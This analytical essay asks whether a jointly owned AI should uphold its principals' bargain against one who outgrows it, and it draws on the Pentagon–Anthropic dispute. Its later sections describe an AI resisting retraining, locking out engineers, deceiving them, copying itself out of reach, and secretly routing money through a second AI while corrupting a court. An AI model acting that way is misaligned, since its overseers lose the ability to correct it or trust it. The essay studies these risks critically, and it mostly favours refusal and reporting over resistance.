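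Renegotiation clauses can also set a standard for the new terms. A model contract for oil exploration in Qatar required the parties to restore its "economic equilibrium" if new laws changed the contractor's finances. According to Klaus Peter Berger, a legal scholar whom O'Keefe cites, a duty to renegotiate usually requires parties to share relevant information and bars them from changing the situation during the talks to strengthen their position. That would rule out a last-minute reserve programme. But one tribunal held that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree", so the contract still needs a rule for what happens after a deadlock.

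Finally, A and B could leave some decisions to a third party. An expert could estimate their fallbacks, much as appraisers value companies. A dispute board, usually three neutral specialists who follow a project from the start, could interpret vague terms before a disagreement grew. Arbitrators could settle any remaining disputes, and courts in most countries will enforce their awards. O'Keefe recommends trying cheaper methods first. These methods work best for companies, because a government that has become more powerful than its partners may be able to ignore a court.

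### Mixed designs

A and B could split part of the AI's output equally forever and divide the rest as they would in a fresh bargain. The table compares this with other designs. The reserve programme from the arming game costs 5, and the last column shows what A would gain at the first review by building it.

| Design | Split after the mild shift | Split after the strong shift | Gain from the reserve programme |
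|---|---|---|---|
| Locked at 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50, so A prefers to leave | 0 |
| Everything open to review | 60/40 | 75/25 | 10 |
| Shares move at most 4 points per review | 54/46 | 54/46, so A prefers to leave | 4 |
| 55% fixed, 45% open to review | 54.5/45.5 | 61.25/38.75 | 4.5 |

With 55 percent of the output fixed, A has no reason to build the programme for a single review and stays in the project after the strong shift. Any fixed portion between 50 and 60 percent has both effects. The 4-point cap also deters A from building the programme for a single review, but it does not keep A in the project.

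The fixed portion works less well when arming costs little. If the reserve programme cost only 2, A and B would have to fix more than 80 percent to deter it. A's share after the strong shift would then be below 55, and A would leave. A and B could add an exception that gives a principal who would otherwise leave just enough to stay, as with a frozen baseline.

A formula can lower the cost of each review. If that cost fell from 8 to 0.5, the best interval in the earlier model would fall from four years to one. But a formula can update only the numbers that the founders thought to include, and the voting rules of the IMF and Intelsat show that its effect depends heavily on what it measures and whether it applies automatically. A and B could use a formula for routine changes in shares and hold less frequent full reviews for questions the formula doesn't cover.

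The fixed part should probably contain more than a share of the output. Bans on sabotage, rights of inspection and a fair procedure for reviews are good candidates, because each principal could support them without knowing whether it would end up stronger or weaker. The split of computing time and the technical details of the target should stay open to review, since A and B are more likely to get these wrong at the start. They should also be able to change the fixed part if both agree, because they might discover a serious mistake in it. Requiring a second vote several years later would make it harder for A to get B's consent during a temporary crisis.

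## Whether the AI should uphold the bargain against a principal who outgrows it

If A becomes strong enough, it may be able to ignore locked terms, exit penalties and courts. To guard against this, the principals could build the shared AI to uphold their bargain even when one of them tells it to stop. This raises the questions of whether an AI could do so and whether anyone should want one that can defy a party it serves.

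### What could hold a stronger principal

The AI cannot keep A in the bargain just by threatening to stop work. Something else has to make leaving worse for A, because after the strong shift A gets 50 per period under the old terms and 60 outside them. A shutdown would therefore leave A 10 better off and B 40 worse off.

Forethought describes a device that advanced AI might make possible, in which each power installs the terms in an AI system that can damage that power's own interests if it breaks the deal. Like an exit penalty, the damage would have to exceed 100 points to keep A at 50/50 after the strong shift, and 400 if A's fallback later rose to 90. A fixed deposit might be too small by then, whereas an AI could raise the penalty as A grew. But if the AI had a 2 percent chance per period of wrongly concluding that A had cheated, a penalty of 400 would reduce A's payoff by an average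 of 8 points per period, about a sixth of its share.

Each power could also put an AI in charge of retaliating if the other broke the bargain, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack, but expects an AI to match its response to the size of the breach. Either way, B has to know that A's system will do what A claims, because A might show inspectors one system and run another.

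The principals could avoid some of this suspicion by building an enforcer together. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military that is strong enough to deter both countries from breaking their deal and is controlled by AI systems bound to uphold it. In the past, everyone would have tried to capture an enforcer that powerful. Forethought thinks joint design could in principle make an AI's motives tamper-proof and easy to verify, but nobody can yet verify them well enough to trust an AI with an army.

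A less dramatic option is merging. A and B could combine their AI programmes so thoroughly that neither could run one alone. The members of the European Union did something similar when they gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make themselves too dependent on each other to fight. A and B would have to merge early, because A has little reason to do so once it is ahead. Merging also would not stop A from growing in other ways.

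| Device | What B must be able to check | What A must not control alone |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that punishes its own builder | That it really will punish A | Its off switch and its training |
| A jointly built enforcer | That it has the agreed goals | Its weights, machines and weapons |
| Merged programmes | That A has no second programme | Enough staff and chips to start again |

Even a faithful shared AI would not be enough if A's other AI agents could undermine the bargain. Suppose two companies agree to split their future profits from AGI and to follow common safety standards, but one tells its AI to maximise the value of its shares. The AI might secretly earn money through a second AI and pay it directly to the shareholders, so that the partner could not claim any. The AI might also corrupt the court that heard the dispute, and a partner that expected such behaviour would not sign the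 agreement.

Under a proposal called law-following AI, both companies would build their advanced agents to obey the law and treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, would check the agents, and neither company could use AI in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it. The inspection is the weak point, because a company that wants to cheat also wants to fool the inspector. Also, if inspectors can tell whether an agent will obey the law, they could perhaps check directly whether it will harm the other side.

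An AI that upheld a bargain might do so for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could preserve detailed goals far into the future. Human institutions drift as members die and successors reinterpret the rules, but a digital system can keep exact copies of itself and correct errors. They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. This assumes that its builders can give it the goals they intend. If they got the goals slightly wrong, the same methods would preserve the mistake.

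### The case for holding A to the terms

The argument for upholding the bargain has four premises: A consented to the terms, the principals meant them to apply if one outgrew the other, B relied on them, and upholding them does less harm than giving way to A.

How well the second premise holds depends on the deal. When two rival powers agree to share future resources whichever of them wins, the deal is meant to bind the winner, so releasing the winner would cancel it in the only situation where it matters. But if A and B settled on 50/50 because their fallbacks were equal, and never discussed what would happen if one pulled ahead, A can say that it never promised to keep those terms.

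B's reliance on the bargain matters most when B has given up something it cannot recover. If B closed its AI programme because the terms were supposed to last, A's departure would leave B worse off than if it had never signed. If B kept its programme and spent its 50 points a period as it liked, it would lose a good arrangement but remain independent.

Upholding the bargain can hurt B, the party it is supposed to protect, if the AI insists on the original split. Suppose A is free to leave after the strong shift, and the AI refuses to apply any split except 50/50. A leaves, and B's income falls from 50 to 10. B would much rather have accepted 60/40, the split that the least-change rule recommends. The AI should therefore uphold B's right to refuse new terms, and apply them if B accepts.

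### Changed circumstances and bad founding terms

A might argue that changed circumstances release it from its promise. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out this doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus*, which does not cover a shift in power that A and B foresaw. An unforeseen change counts only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach.

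A would probably fail these further conditions too, because its duty to share equally hasn't changed, and staying has only become less attractive than leaving. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Hungary, which wanted to escape a 1977 treaty that committed it and Czechoslovakia to building dams on the Danube. The court accepted that the project might have become less profitable, but found that this did not radically transform the parties' obligations. If A had grown by secretly using the shared AI, the rule about a state's own breach would also count against it.

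Under the convention's procedure, a state that wants to leave must notify the others and normally give them at least three months to object. If they object, the parties must look for a peaceful solution. A shared AI could likewise keep following the old terms while a tribunal heard A's case, so it would not have to judge the case itself.

A harder objection is Jefferson's complaint that past decisions should not rule the present. Buchanan expected human enforcers to grow reluctant to defend terms that no longer matched the parties' strength. This reluctance can be unfair to the weaker side, but it also lets people leave agreements that nobody would make today, and an AI might never grow reluctant. One reply is that A and B can change the terms together at any time, so the founders bind A only as long as B's current leaders insist on it. This reply is good after ten years but poor after a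 hundred, because by then B's leaders have merely inherited their veto. The AI's power to enforce the terms could lapse after, say, 20 years unless both principals renewed it, but that would bring back the dangers of an expiry date.

The founding terms may also have been mistaken or unjust. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening to use force illegally, and fraud or a serious error can also invalidate a state's consent. If B won its half by threatening to bomb A's data centres, A has a good reason to reject the terms whether or not it has since gained power, and an AI that enforced them would be helping an extortionist. However, a principal that has just outgrown a bargain has a strong incentive to find flaws in it, so a tribunal should examine the evidence before the AI changes anything. If the terms require the AI to seriously harm people outside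 the bargain, the AI should refuse without waiting for a ruling.

### The danger of an AI that resists

The most serious objection concerns safety. People need to be able to correct or shut down an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. If A and B train their AI to resist one of them for the sake of the bargain, it may also learn to resist correction in other situations.

Even a well-meaning AI would have trouble telling repairs from breaches of the bargain. A's engineers might retrain it to fix a dangerous fault or to make it favour A, and the two could look much the same to the AI. Suppose A makes 1,000 changes to the system over the years, 950 of them repairs and 50 breaches. If the AI judges each change correctly nine times out of ten, it will resist 45 breaches and 95 repairs, so about two thirds of its resistance will be mistaken. An AI whose goals had gone wrong would do worse, because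 it would have a motive to treat repairs as breaches.

How much this matters depends on what the AI does when it objects.

| Response | Can people still correct or stop the AI? | Weakness after the strong shift |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse A's new instructions | Yes | A can leave and get 60 |
| Tell B what A asked for | Yes | B may have no way to respond |
| Suspend service | Yes, if people can restart it | B loses 40 per period and A gains 10 |
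| Act against A | Perhaps not | A mistake could start a conflict |

The safety objection barely applies to refusal. If the AI wrongly refuses a repair, the principals lose some time while B or an arbitrator approves it, and A can still switch the system off in an emergency. Telling B is also fairly safe if both principals agreed at the founding that the AI would report such requests to each of them.

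Suspension is riskier, because an AI that can decide to stop serving hospitals has a lot of leverage. The principals should specify in advance what triggers a suspension, and let people end it. Suspension is also a poor sanction, because it harms A less as A's fallback improves, and after the strong shift A would welcome it.

The objection applies in full when the AI acts against A, for example by locking out its engineers, deceiving them, disabling its data centres or copying itself somewhere A cannot reach. These actions work only if A cannot stop the AI. Forethought's joint military has the same problem. If either power could switch it off alone, it would deter neither. If both had to agree to switch it off, A could not correct a fault that benefited B. A deposit held by a third party avoids much of this danger, since paying it to B does not require an AI that can resist anyone.

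Developers' published rules for their own models stop at about the same point. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to refuse instructions as a conscientious objector, but says it should not lie, sabotage its work, escape or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, it should stop helping and become passive, but still not fight back. Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown.

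Anthropic's constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when Claude's principals disagree about safety. A and B can't simply copy it, because they have nobody above them. Their bargain would have to specify a joint procedure for correcting the AI, so that retraining by A alone counted as unauthorised. It could still let either of them stop the AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

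A dispute in 2026 showed how a powerful party may react to terms it no longer accepts, and to the idea that an AI might enforce them. The US defence department was using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, it told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

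The department held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use the technology within the law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the defence department and others up to six months to phase them out.

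The disputed terms were purely contractual, and Claude itself enforced none of them. Once the model was in place, Anthropic could not see how the department used it, alter it or shut it down. But a department memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. On 27 August it ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, holding that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

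In a separate case under another law, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion on 25 September, ruling 2–1 for the government. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, and that Claude would then refuse work the department believed its contract allowed.

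By early October the department had moved to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

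The two sides were a supplier and a customer, so we can learn little from the case about who should control an AI that belongs to both parties, but more about trust. The appeals court accepted the department's fear of what Anthropic might do to Claude, even though Anthropic had no access to the models already in use. A would have more reason for such a fear if B had trained the shared AI and the AI could enforce the terms. Anthropic refused new terms but repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. That is about the mildest way to uphold a bargain, and it did not prevent a serious conflict.

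### Trying the responses on harder cases

Suppose that after the strong shift, A orders the shared AI to apply a 75/25 split. The AI should refuse, tell B about the order and keep to 50/50 while they talk. If B accepts 60/40, the AI should apply it. If they cannot agree and the bargain allows A to leave, the AI should let A leave.

Refusal is much more powerful when A's strength comes from its ability to take the shared AI. In the earlier hold-up example, an AI that would not work for A without B's consent would raise B's share from 15 to 40, the same increase that effective kill switches and split weights would produce. The AI does not have to fight A, because its work is what A would be trying to take.

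The stronger party can also be a majority. Suppose four principals get 25 each, and three of them want a new target that would raise the total from 100 to 120, giving them 33 each and the fourth 21. If the founding terms allow three out of four to change the target, the AI should adopt the new one. If the terms require everyone's consent, it should refuse, even though the new target produces more. The three can still offer the holdout an equal share of 30. The holdout might demand as much as 45, which would leave the others no better off, but that risk is a reason to choose a different voting rule at the founding. If the AI ignored a veto whenever the total would rise, any of the four could lose their veto in a later dispute.

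Stopping the AI should take fewer votes than changing its target. If the other three discover a dangerous fault, they should be able to pause the system without the holdout's permission. Each of them would lose as much as the holdout during the pause, which gives them some reason not to misuse the power to pause.

The hardest case is a principal that can retrain the AI. If A can reliably remove the AI's commitment to the bargain, that commitment doesn't protect B. Suppose instead that A has a 50 percent chance of success, which is worth 70 as in the hold-up example, and falls back on its own programme, worth 20, if it fails. A can then expect 45 by breaking away, and a fresh bargain gives B 27.5. Even imperfect protection against retraining is worth having, because B does better by joining than by staying out with 20 as long as A's chance of success is below 80 percent.

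Protection from retraining should come from people and hardware, such as keys split between the principals and tamper-resistant records of which version is running. If the AI protected itself by hiding or sabotaging A's equipment, it would create the danger raised in the safety objection.

If A can replace the AI, it may not need to retrain it. The California court noted that Claude models do not receive updates like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the defence department and its cloud providers test each model before use. A and B could both test every successor to their shared AI, and either could reject one that no longer upheld the bargain. But if B's tests cannot detect such a change, B may be protected only until the next upgrade.
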